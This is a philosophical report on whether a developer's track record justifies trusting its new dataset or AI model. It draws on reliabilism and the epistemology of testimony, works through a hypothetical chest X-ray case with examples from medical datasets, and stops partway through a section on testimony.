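# Trusting a dataset or AI model because of who made it: reliabilism and the developer's track record

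## The question and the argument from track record

Most people who use a dataset or an artificial intelligence (AI) model did not make it, and many have no practical way to examine it. They often trust it because the developer's earlier work held up. Whether that is a good reason is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds for belief. Two parts of epistemology are directly relevant, namely reliabilism, the view that a belief should be evaluated by how often its source is right, and the philosophy of testimony, the study of when one person's word gives another a reason to believe.

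Suppose a hospital research group wants software that flags enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. A developer offers it a new dataset of 200,000 chest X-rays, each labeled for the conditions it shows, and a model that the developer trained on those images. The group can spare one radiologist for a few afternoons, so it cannot check every label, and nobody in the group could tell from the model's parameters whether the model works. But the group does know that the developer has released twenty datasets and models before, of which eighteen turned out to be sound and two did not.

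The case is invented but ordinary. Five large public collections each hold between 112,120 and 371,920 chest X-rays, according to *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, and their labels come mainly from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports.

### Where inspection runs out

At thirty seconds an image, one radiologist would need about 1,670 hours to look through 200,000 X-rays, or some ten months of full-time work. A second opinion on each image would double that. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that relabelling by hand on a large scale "remains impractical". It would also remove much of the reason for using someone else's dataset, since a group with the resources to relabel the whole collection could do much of the work of making its own.

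Checking a sample takes much less work than checking every image. If the radiologist checks 300 images drawn at random and finds all of them correctly labelled, the group can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the images are mislabelled. But a condition that occurs in one image in 500 is more likely than not to be missing from the sample. Some faults also cannot be found by looking at images one at a time. For *PulmoX-Net*, a program that classifies lung diseases, a radiologist and a respiratory physician reviewed 198 of the 6,743 images in the public dataset its makers used, and initially agreed on 184. The files carried no patient identifiers, so the team could not tell whether X-rays of the same patient had ended up in both the training data and the test data, which would make the program look better than it is. Reviewing the other 6,545 images would not have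 settled this.

Full inspection sometimes happens, though it can come late. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of the standard benchmark for software that sorts documents by type. About 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters. The benchmark dates from 2015, and by the time of the audit the best model had a reported error rate of 1.2 per cent on it, far below the error rate of the labels used to score it. Of 34 papers they surveyed, 23 tested document classification only on this dataset.

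An inspector also has to know what to check the labels against. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) compared the labels in MIMIC-CXR, a widely used chest X-ray collection, with radiologists' own readings of 2,160 studies. The radiologists confirmed an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies, but the dataset's labels marked only 14 of those. The labels came from software that reads the doctors' written reports, and it had mostly read them correctly. In 1,011 of the 1,066 missed cases, the report did not mention the heart's size, perhaps because the doctors had a more urgent question to answer. An inspector who checked the labels against the reports would therefore have found little wrong with them.

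That limits what faster inspection can do. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) describes using language models to find disagreements between labels and reports in CT-RATE, a large collection of chest CT scans. A language model can read reports much faster than a radiologist can, but comparing a label with a report will not reveal what the report left out.

The hospital's model raises a different difficulty, because what it has learned sits in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and reading them would not show the group what the model will do with the next X-ray. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter to whether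 one should believe the result. A process is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but the distinction also applies to the hospital's case. The labelling of the X-rays may be opaque to the group only for now, since the developer could say who did it, from what material, and how they settled disagreements. The model's workings may well be essentially opaque to everyone in the group, in which case publishing the weights would help them little. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compared AI with aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot evaluate directly either.

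Developers also withhold information, sometimes with good reason. The written reports behind the labels may identify patients, and a company may want to hide its training methods from competitors. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) accept that privacy, safety and competition can each weigh against full openness. They also observe that outsiders are often badly placed to judge whether a developer acts on its stated principles. This matters for anyone who hopes to rely on what they know about the developer instead of inspecting the dataset or model.

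### Soundness, justification and trust

In this report, an artefact is a dataset or trained AI model released for others to use. Its developer is the person, team or institution that makes it and is responsible for it. An artefact is sound if it does what its developer says it does, within the stated limits, and faulty if it does not. Soundness therefore depends on the developer's claim as well as on the data. For example, the heart labels in MIMIC-CXR are a fair guide to what radiologists wrote down but a very poor guide to what the X-rays show. The same file would be sound if its developer offered it as a guide to what radiologists wrote, but faulty if offered as a guide to what the X-rays show.

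The group wants a justified belief that the new dataset is sound, one it has proper grounds for holding rather than a lucky guess. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) looked for what makes beliefs justified by comparing how people form them. Perception, memory and good reasoning produce beliefs that seem justified, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce beliefs that seem unjustified. Goldman proposed that the first group of processes is reliable, meaning that the beliefs they produce are generally true, while the second group often produces error. Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs.

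For Goldman, a process that sometimes errs can still justify the beliefs it produces. A justified belief can therefore be false, and two faulty releases out of twenty do not by themselves rule out a justified belief in the next one. Goldman also did not require the believer to be able to state the justification. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence may still be justified in believing it. Both points seem to help the hospital group. But Goldman was writing about processes in a believer's mind, and a developer's procedure for collecting and labelling X-rays produces datasets, so applying his account to that procedure takes some argument. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends process reliabilism to the outputs of algorithms, calling the result computational reliabilism.

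Testimony is someone's word, taken as a source of knowledge. If the group believes the documentation's statement that two radiologists read every image, it is relying on testimony. It is less clear whether the 200,000 sets of labels are also testimony, or whether using the model means taking anyone's word for anything.

People speak of trusting a dataset and of trusting the company behind it, but the word may mean different things in the two cases. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance. To rely on something is to expect it to perform, and a failure brings disappointment. Trust, on most accounts, also involves something that can be betrayed, such as goodwill or a commitment. If the hospital's model misses enlarged hearts, the group will be disappointed in the model. If it then emerges that the developer knew about the fault and said nothing,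 the group may reasonably feel betrayed by the developer. Trust is one party's attitude towards another, whereas trustworthiness is a quality of that other party, so people can trust someone who is not trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification, very likely with the trust of her patients. Prejudice can also lead people to doubt someone who deserves to be believed.

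### Outcomes, conduct and reputation

The phrase "track record" covers several things that a buyer might know about a developer. The outcome record is how the developer's earlier artefacts turned out in use. The hospital's developer has produced eighteen sound artefacts and two faulty ones. The conduct record is how the developer has behaved in making, documenting, correcting and withdrawing artefacts. The same outcome record is compatible with very different conduct. The hospital's developer may have found both faults itself, told every user within a week and issued corrected versions, or it may have kept quiet until an outsider published the errors and then disputed them.

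When people call a developer responsible, they are usually describing its conduct. Brundage and colleagues adopt a definition from Askell and colleagues, on which responsible AI development means taking steps to give AI systems "an acceptably low risk of harming their users or society" and, ideally, to make them more likely to do good. Under this definition, developers test safety and security as they build, and evaluate the likely social impact before release. They are also willing to abandon a project that fails a high bar of safety, and to delay a release until they have established that it poses no risk to consumers or the public. These are all things a developer does or is prepared to do. A developer could do all of them and still release a dataset with bad labels because of an honest mistake that its tests missed, and a careless developer could release several good datasets by luck.

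Reputation is what other people believe about a developer's record. It can be accurate, but it can also rest on almost no evidence, as it did for two health datasets on Kaggle, a website where users share data. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) found no account of when, where, why or how the data in these datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, were collected. They also found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models on the datasets, and evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice.

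*‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that when two of the researchers raised concerns about one such study, its corresponding author cited 25 other articles that had used the same data and called the dataset "a commonly accepted resource". Each of those 25 could have adopted the data because earlier articles had. The journal retracted the paper because its authors could not say where the data came from or whether they were accurate. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles based on the two datasets, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where some of the investigators work. The datasets had gained a reputation without any known developer behind them. A developer can gain one in the same way, when people use its products because others do.

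Evidence about conduct also needs care. Kaggle later took down a different dataset, a set of supposed stroke photographs that included pictures of film stars, months after researchers had flagged it. Retraction Watch reported in *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* that the reason was copyright. The removal therefore doesn't show that Kaggle polices the quality of its data, though someone who knew only that the site had withdrawn a bad dataset might think so.

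### The four premises

The hospital group's argument for trusting the new dataset and model because of the developer's track record would have four premises.

1. **Record.** Most of the developer's earlier artefacts were sound, and the user has good reason to believe so.
2. **Sameness.** The new artefact comes from the same kind of process as the earlier ones.
3. **Transfer.** The next product of a process that has mostly yielded sound artefacts is probably sound.
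4. **Entitlement.** A user with good reason to think an artefact sound may rely on it without inspecting it.

If all four hold, the group may use what it has been offered without checking it first. But Record requires the group to have good reason for its belief about the past, while Sameness and Transfer, as stated, need only be true. Since Entitlement applies to a user with good reason to think the artefact sound, the argument leaves open whether the group also needs evidence that the process is unchanged, or whether it is enough that the process is unchanged. A reliabilist like Goldman will tend to require less of the group here than a philosopher who thinks that believers must have access to their own justification.

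Record is a claim about outcomes, which can take a long time to become known. "Eighteen sound releases" may mean only that nobody has yet found a fault in any of the eighteen. Many users would have counted RVL-CDIP as a success in 2018. The source of the group's figure also matters. If the developer supplied it, the record rests on the developer's word, and a reputation among other hospitals is only as reliable as the checks those hospitals made.

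The trouble with Sameness is the word "kind". Goldman noted that one can describe a process broadly or narrowly, and that its success rate partly depends on the description. Suppose that five of the developer's twenty releases were medical-image datasets, and that both failures were among those five. Then the developer's record is eighteen out of twenty overall, but three out of five for medical images. The group can't tell from the list of releases which figure to use. The developer may also have changed its staff or its labelling software since the last release. And the group is considering both a dataset and a model, which the developer may have made by quite different processes.

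Transfer is the step from what a process has done to what it will do next. At face value, a record of eighteen sound releases out of twenty gives a new release a 90 per cent chance of being sound. But the hospital group needs two sound artefacts. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance that both are sound is between 80 and 90 per cent, depending on how far their faults coincide. They probably coincide a good deal, since a model that learns from wrong labels tends to repeat them. The 90 per cent figure is also open to doubt, because the sample is small and isn't random. The developer chose which projects to take on and which to release. Goldman held that inferences from varied or random samples justify a belief better than inferences from narrow or biased ones, and the group may not know which kind of sample it has.

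Someone could accept everything so far and still reject Entitlement. A nine-in-ten chance of soundness may be enough for a group checking whether the images suit a research question, but far too low for one that will let the model decide which patients see a cardiologist. Some checks also take so little work that skipping them is hard to excuse, whatever the developer's record. The Kaggle tables held thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real patient data, and an afternoon of checking would have revealed both.

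People rely on complex machines they have never inspected, as passengers do when they board an aircraft. Brundage and colleagues point out that passengers' trust in a manufacturer rests on the laws, norms and institutions around aviation safety, not on the manufacturer's publicity. If so, passengers may skip inspecting the aircraft partly because someone else has inspected it. The hospital group would want to know whether anyone has inspected its X-rays.

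## How reliabilism links a developer's record to what it makes

Goldman illustrates reliability with an example that has the same structure as Transfer, the step from a process's record to its next product. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes it at length. In the example, an espresso machine makes you a good cup today. If the machine is reliable and you still have it tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. You have much less reason to expect another good cup if the machine is unreliable and you were lucky today.

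In the hospital's case, either the model or the developer could correspond to the espresso machine. The model produces verdicts about hearts from X-rays, and the developer produces datasets and models. The group knows how the developer's earlier products turned out, but it has no experience of this model's verdicts. Durán and Formanek's theory is about things like the model, and they do not extend it to support trust in a developer's next release.

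### Computational reliabilism

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general already adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so, which would explain why they use models whose workings nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek wanted to show when relying on opaque computer simulations is justified. Simulations are opaque in Humphreys's sense because they carry out too many steps for anyone to check. If believing a result required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of most simulations.

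They therefore drop that requirement. They define a person's belief about the results of a simulation as justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. This is Goldman's view applied to computers, except that Durán and Formanek think scientists should also have to show that the process is reliable. A researcher who relies on a procedure for checking simulations must be able to give reasons for thinking that it works. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by scattering residents at random. If the program that supplies the random numbers is defective, the results are worthless however good the rest of the simulation is. The researcher needs a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. For the hospital group, the chain includes whoever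 decided that eighteen of the developer's earlier releases were sound.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability. The strongest, in their view, is verification and validation, because it rests on mathematics. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it, and validation checks how well the program's results match the world for the intended use. Validating the hospital's model would mean comparing its results with radiologists' readings of X-rays that were not used to train it.

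Robustness analysis compares models built in different ways. If they agree on a result, the result is less likely to be a by-product of one model's simplifications. For instance, two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although the share of people affected was 5 to 10 per cent higher in one of them.

The remaining two sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek call expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where validation data are scarce and more of the justification has to come from experts. A hospital considering a new model that no outsider has tested is in a somewhat similar position.

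In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the sources, now called reliability indicators, into three types. A belief in an algorithm's output is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. The system includes the people and practices around the program as well as the code.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | What the hospital group might look for |
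|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How people collect and curate data, build, test and maintain the algorithm | Error rates on X-rays from other hospitals |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Whether the algorithm makes proper use of scientific concepts and expertise | A definition of "enlarged heart" that radiologists accept |
| Social construction of reliability | How scientific and other communities debate, test and accept the results | Published criticism, and the developer's answers to it |

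Durán does not think good technical performance is enough to make a model reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported a predictive accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original result was not just due to memorised data. Durán still regards the network as unreliable because it drew on no theory or evidence about what makes someone a criminal.

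The third type of indicator can matter even when the science is good. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drugs, picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then pointed out that the drug could expose patients with weak immune systems to other viruses. That debate helped settle when people should accept the system's suggestion.

### Where developers come in

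A "history of implementations" is a track record of methods. In Durán and Formanek's example, a designer choosing between a ring and a star layout for a simulated network can draw on how each layout worked in earlier projects. Durán's example from machine learning is best-first search, which explores a network of connected items by following the most promising link first. BenevolentAI uses it to search for drugs, and the method's success elsewhere counts in the system's favour. That success is separate from the past successes of BenevolentAI itself and of the company behind it.

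Durán treats failure the same way. The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from becoming a catastrophe. Durán says competent programmers learn to avoid such practices, but does not draw the separate lesson that hospitals should be wary of the manufacturer's next machine.

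The theory includes the makers of an algorithm under expert knowledge, one of its indicators of reliability. They choose the data, set the parameters and decide what a term such as "healthy" will mean in the code. Durán also includes physicians and chemists who may know nothing about programming but can tell when a system gets their field wrong. Durán and Formanek take their account of expertise from the sociologists Collins and Evans, who hold that people acquire it by joining a group of experts and can lose it by spending time away. The indicator therefore concerns what the makers know and can do now, and a record of earlier products is at most evidence of that.

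Ratti and Graves (2022), in *Explainable machine learning practices*, come closer to evaluating the developer. According to Durán, they argue that documentation of the developers' motives, along with the code and specification, is an indicator of a machine-learning system's reliability. This would help the hospital group a good deal. If the documentation stated that the developer left out bedside X-rays because its labelling software handled them badly, the group would learn of a weakness that a list of image counts would not reveal, and could judge whether the decision was reasonable. But such documentation is about the choices behind this model. It belongs to the developer's conduct record, and even a developer releasing its first model could supply it.

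The hospital argues that eighteen good releases out of twenty are a reason to trust the twenty-first. So to base this argument on computational reliabilism, someone has to add the developer's own outcome record to the list of indicators.

### Should the developer's own record count?

There is a good case for also considering the developer's record. Durán and Formanek follow the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who holds that techniques have their own history of successes and failures and can support belief in a model "when properly used". Whether a technique is properly used depends on who is using it. Having two radiologists label every X-ray is a good technique, but it achieves little if the second can see the first one's answer and usually goes along with it. Two developers could both write "double reading" in their documentation and produce datasets of very different quality. A record of how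 their earlier datasets turned out might reveal this difference.

Durán's remarks about documentation support this. Programmers do not document every line of code, and even complete documentation can miss the small interpretations and unspoken habits that shape a system. If those habits affect whether the product is sound, examining their results seems a sensible way to learn about them. Durán and Formanek also describe experts as the main actors in creating the history of implementations, so the history of a method is already partly a history of the people who used it. Durán also does not claim that the list of indicators is complete.

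When two radiologists read an X-ray independently, the label is more likely to be right, but a developer's record of eighteen earlier datasets does not make any label in a new one more accurate. The record can only be a sign of something else, such as careful labelling, that has probably continued. Durán allows for indicators that are means of conferring reliability and indicators that have some reliability-conferring property, but a past record is hard to fit into either group.

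A related objection is that the record may add little once the group has better evidence. Suppose the earlier models were sound because the developer tested each one at five outside hospitals and dropped those that failed. If the group can read the new model's results on the same tests, it gains little from hearing that the earlier models passed. The record is most useful to people who cannot see the developer's evidence, and it should become less useful as that evidence becomes available.

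Durán and Formanek also warn that a method with a good history in one domain can be unreliable in a completely different one. The Ariane 5 rocket is an example. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes how it left its course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused software modules from the earlier Ariane 4 without properly checking that they suited the new rocket's flight path. The software tried to convert the figure for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, but the figure was too large to fit. The same software had worked on every Ariane 4 flight, but none of those flights had produced such a large figure.

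These objections limit the extension but do not rule it out. A developer's record can count as indirect evidence about a new product because it is a sign that the developer applies its methods well. The record counts for more when the product calls for the same skills as the earlier work and when the group can find out little about the product itself.

### Frequency and propensity

Someone who calls a process reliable may mean that it has mostly succeeded, which is a frequency, or that it would mostly succeed, which is a propensity. The hospital's developer has a frequency of eighteen sound releases out of twenty, and nothing that happens later can change that. A propensity is a tendency that a process can have before anyone tests it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever having been dropped. A developer that has never released anything can therefore already have a strong tendency to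 produce sound datasets.

Durán and Formanek leave room for both readings. Durán later chooses propensity, following the philosopher William Alston, who considers a method reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases. Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". A careless developer may have a good record through luck. Even if a developer is careful, a perfect record built only on datasets of routine adult X-rays is very weak evidence of how well it would manage with newborns.

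Durán says that nothing in *Beyond transparency* depends on whether reliability is a frequency or a propensity, but the choice matters for Transfer. If the developer has a 90 per cent propensity to produce sound releases in conditions like the present ones, it follows almost immediately that the next release has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. It is harder to infer that propensity from a record of eighteen sound releases out of twenty. If "reliable" refers only to past frequency, it is easy to establish that the developer is reliable, but this implies nothing about the next release. An argument that establishes reliability as a frequency and then uses it as a propensity has not defended the step from one to the other.

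Propensities also depend on circumstances, which is why Alston speaks of an appropriate range of cases. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or came close to, the judgement of local clinicians. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. A developer whose staff know how one country's hospitals write reports and take X-rays may also be reliable only locally.

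### The developer, the model and the single verdict

The hospital group might care about the reliability of the developer, of the model, or of the verdict on one patient, and these can differ a great deal. Suppose that 90 per cent of the developer's models are sound, that a sound model gives the right verdict on 95 per cent of X-rays, and that a faulty one does so on 60 per cent. If the group took one of the developer's models at random and showed it a random X-ray, the chance of a right verdict would be:

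0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.855 + 0.060 = 0.915

The average is 91.5 per cent, but each model in the example is right either 95 or 60 per cent of the time, and the hospital will use only one of them. Over 1,000 X-rays, the group would expect 85 errors based on the average, but a sound model would make about 50 and a faulty one about 400.

A health service that bought many models from this developer could expect roughly 91.5 per cent of their verdicts to be right overall. Someone who knows only the figures above could also reasonably have that level of confidence in the model's first verdict. But the model's verdicts are not independent, since they all come from the same model. If the first few turn out to be wrong, the group should start to suspect that its model is faulty and expect many more errors.

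This is why even a small test of the model can outweigh the developer's record. Suppose the radiologist checks the verdicts on 20 randomly chosen X-rays, which takes about ten minutes. If 19 are right, the probability that the model is sound rises from 90 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. If only 12 are right, it falls to less than one in a thousand. The test is this informative because the example assumes a wide gap in accuracy between sound and faulty models. If faulty models were right 90 per cent of the time, a score of 19 out of 20 would raise the probability only from 90 to about 93 per cent, and the group would need a much larger sample.

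How far to believe a particular verdict from a sound model depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the model's accuracy. Suppose one patient in ten has an enlarged heart, and the model is right 95 per cent of the time both for enlarged hearts and for normal ones. Among 1,000 patients, it will flag 95 of the 100 enlarged hearts and 45 of the 900 normal ones, so about 68 per cent of its 140 flags will be right. Its all-clears will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A cardiologist looking at a flagged patient should therefore be much less confident than "95 per cent accurate" suggests. The developer's record of nine sound models in ten is an even less direct guide to whether the flag is right.

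The levels also affect who counts as justified. Suppose two hospitals know the same things about a developer, but one gets a sound model from it and the other gets a faulty one. On Durán's definition, the first hospital's staff are justified in believing their model's outputs and the second's are not, though neither group can tell whether its model is sound. If the process that matters is instead "relying on this developer's models", both are justified to the same degree. Choosing between these descriptions is a case of the generality problem, which arises because any process belongs to many types with different success rates.

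### Can users bypass opacity?

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They write that computational reliabilism answers the problem of opacity by making "no attempts to solve it". Physicians can accept that nobody can survey the algorithm, and look elsewhere for reasons to trust it.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions whether this can work. One challenge concerns how warrant, or good standing, passes from one thing to another. Best-first search may be an excellent method, but a system that uses it can still fail because its data are poor, so a reliable part does not guarantee a reliable whole. The hospital's argument has more steps, from earlier products to the developer, from the developer to the new model, and from the model to the verdict on a patient. As the calculation showed, confidence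 that is reasonable at one step may be badly misplaced at another.

Alvarado also argues that features internal to a computational system may be indispensable to its reliability. Durán and Jongsma partly concede this by adding transparency to the list of indicators and calling it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable. That fits awkwardly with the plan to establish reliability without seeing inside the algorithm. They reasonably point out, however, that a program that produces a picture of which parts of an input influence a model's output is usually opaque itself, so anyone relying on the picture still needs some reason to think the program works.

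The third challenge is what Alvarado calls error-related opacity. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whom Durán quotes, says that when deep learning goes wrong, people may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the environment. This makes a developer's record harder to use. If the developer's two faulty releases both came from a labelling tool that it has since replaced, they are weak evidence against the new dataset. They matter much more if the developer caused them by testing models only on data from the hospital that supplied the training data, and still tests that way. A developer that cannot explain its own failures cannot tell the group which case applies. Bypassing opacity in the new model may therefore require a detailed understanding of what went wrong in the old ones.

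### Rare but serious errors

Counting successes treats all failures alike. In a 2020 talk that Durán discusses, Humphreys argued that this is a mistake, because some "statistically insignificant but serious errors" undermine a claim to knowledge however rare they are. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then names an innocent person. The error barely changes the program's success rate, but on Humphreys's view, people should no longer judge the program reliable.

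The same complaint applies to a developer's record. "Two faulty releases out of twenty" could mean two datasets with slightly more labelling errors than the developer had stated, or a model that sent seriously ill patients home. A hospital would want to know which, and it can't learn that from a percentage.

Durán accepts that the challenge is real and gives several conditions under which users may keep or revise their judgement. A serious error need not count against the algorithm if it was a random accident, such as a momentary fault in the computation. The user can check by running the algorithm again under similar conditions, and if the same error recurs, it is very unlikely to be bad luck. But this condition will excuse few of the errors that matter in a hospital. A trained image classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so a model that misses a grossly enlarged heart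 will usually miss it again.

For systematic errors, Durán distinguishes between indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing. A face-recognition program may be reliable for bare faces but fail when people wear surgical masks. Its indicators were adequate only for the original conditions, so users should suspend their trust until those conditions return or someone adapts the program, but they need not abandon it. Wu and Zhang's network rested on an incorrect indicator, because accuracy at matching facial features was never a good reason to believe that it could identify criminals. When a better indicator becomes available, users are obliged to revise their judgement.

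Missing indicators are the hardest to deal with. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for their risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were under her name, which nobody had thought to check for. Durán proposes that physicians and researchers debate the outputs, cross-check the critical ones, and let their conclusions override the other indicators where necessary. Durán recognises that checking every output would defeat the purpose of the algorithm. But a critical error is not always recognisable. A physician can question a flag against a patient's name, but if the hospital's model misses an enlarged heart, the result looks like hundreds of other all-clears.

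Durán's idea of suspending trust seems the most useful of these for judging developers. It would let the hospital rely on the developer for adult chest X-rays while withholding judgement on its first dataset of children's scans. Durán also has a fair reply to the claim that one terrible error should cancel a good record. Errors are inevitable, so a standard that rules an algorithm unreliable after one error comes close to requiring certainty, and few radiologists would meet it. But this reply works better for judging whether an algorithm is reliable overall than for deciding where to use it. A hospital can agree that a model is generally reliable and still refuse to use it where the one kind of mistake it makes would kill someone.

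### Accuracy without robustness

A model can be right most of the time for reasons unrelated to the question. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, starts with a case based on the work of DeGrave and colleagues, in which a hospital trains a model to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients come from two different sources, which differ in how much space they show above the patients' shoulders. The model learns to use that space to tell the two groups apart. It does very well in testing because the test images come from the same two sources, but it does less well elsewhere.

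A reliabilist can already object to a model that performs poorly elsewhere. Vandenburgh argues that something would still be wrong even if the model happened to remain accurate in use. Someone who reads a stopped clock at the moment it is correct has a true belief, and a justified one if clocks are generally trustworthy, but does not know the time. On this view, knowledge requires that the belief could not easily have been false. A model that relies on shoulder space could easily have been wrong about a patient who had stood a little differently, so it may justify its users' beliefs without giving them knowledge.

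Vandenburgh compares such models with a well-known legal example. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses in the city. The bus probably belongs to Blue Bus, yet most people think a court should not hold the company liable on that basis, because the figure has no direct connection with this crash. The hospital's reasoning looks uncomfortably similar when it concludes that this release is probably sound because 90 per cent of the developer's releases are.

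The two cases are not quite the same, because the Blue Bus company's share of the traffic did nothing to bring about the crash. If the developer has a good record because it labels X-rays carefully, and it labelled these X-rays with the same care, then that care also helps to explain why this dataset is sound. But if the group knows only the numbers and not why the earlier releases turned out well, the comparison is much harder to reject.

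The argument has even more difficulty meeting another condition on knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains that some philosophers, following Robert Nozick, hold that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. If the hospital's new dataset had been faulty, the developer's earlier releases would have been the same, and a group relying only on those releases would still have believed the dataset was sound. A belief based only on a past record therefore fails this condition, however good the record is.

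Transfer can survive these objections because the premise is only that the next product is probably sound, not that anyone knows it is. The objections are more serious for Entitlement, the premise that the group may then rely on the product without inspecting it. Vandenburgh holds that people need knowledge before they can properly stop inquiring and act. Durán and Jongsma, who defend reliabilism, also think that a physician can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's result but not yet in acting on it, because treatment decisions also depend on the patient's values and on which risks are acceptable. Testing the model on 20 X-rays would not give the group certainty, but the result would probably be different if the model were faulty, whereas the developer's record probably would not.

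## Whether using an artefact is like taking its developer's word

The hospital group has so far treated the developer as a process with a success rate, like Goldman's espresso machine. But the developer has also told the group that two radiologists read every X-ray in the dataset, and that it tested the model at five hospitals. People accept statements like these every day without first asking about success rates. If using the dataset amounts to taking the developer's word, the group may be entitled to use it even without a track record, but if using it is more like reading a thermometer, the group needs a different kind of reason.

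### Does a speaker need a record?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views of what a hearer needs before believing a speaker. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, say the hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a justification.

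For a reductionist, the record has to come first. Most modern reductionists ask whether this speaker is reliable on this subject and this occasion, rather than whether people in general tell the truth. If a friend often announces that he has a new puppy, you can go and check, and after a while you have first-hand reasons to believe him. The hospital group can do this only with releases it has used itself. Suppose it has used three of the twenty. For the other seventeen it depends on reports from other hospitals, and a reductionist will want to know why it believes those. The group may have an answer, for instance that its members know from experience that colleagues elsewhere are frank about software that fails. But if the group copied "eighteen out of twenty" from the developer's website, the figure supports nothing until the group has independent reason to believe the website.

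An anti-reductionist does not require a good record in advance, but a bad one can still matter. Unless something counts against it, the group may believe the developer's statement that two radiologists read every image. The group already knows that two of the earlier releases were faulty. If the developer overstated the accuracy of both, that is a reason to doubt its statements about the new dataset, and the group would need the eighteen successes to answer the doubt. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues similarly that a poor track record or opaque training data can make it reasonable for users not to defer to an AI system. Some anti-reductionists add that hearers must stay alert for defeaters. If so, the group could not protect its right to believe the developer by deliberately not looking for complaints.

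The two camps differ most over a developer nobody has heard of. An anti-reductionist can let the group believe such a developer by default, while a reductionist can do so only if the circumstances supply some other reason. Everyday cases support both sides. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, but someone who believes whatever an anonymous blogger writes seems gullible.

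Part of the difference may lie in what people know about each kind of situation. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), remarks that people giving directions are reliable and used-car salespeople are not, and that familiarity with such situations can justify a belief about a particular stranger. An unknown firm selling a dataset is more like the car salesperson, because it gains from exaggerating and a buyer may take years to find out. Even an anti-reductionist could count that as a reason for doubt. The Kaggle stroke and diabetes data were worse still, since they came with no testimony about their origin for users to accept.

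### What goes on in the speaker

Some philosophers combine the two views. Jennifer Lackey holds that the hearer needs only enough reason that believing the speaker is not irrational, but that the speaker must actually be reliable. Reliabilists have their own version of this question, since Goldman's theory was about processes in the believer's own mind. Goldberg argued in *Relying on Others* (2010) that this focus is too narrow for testimony.

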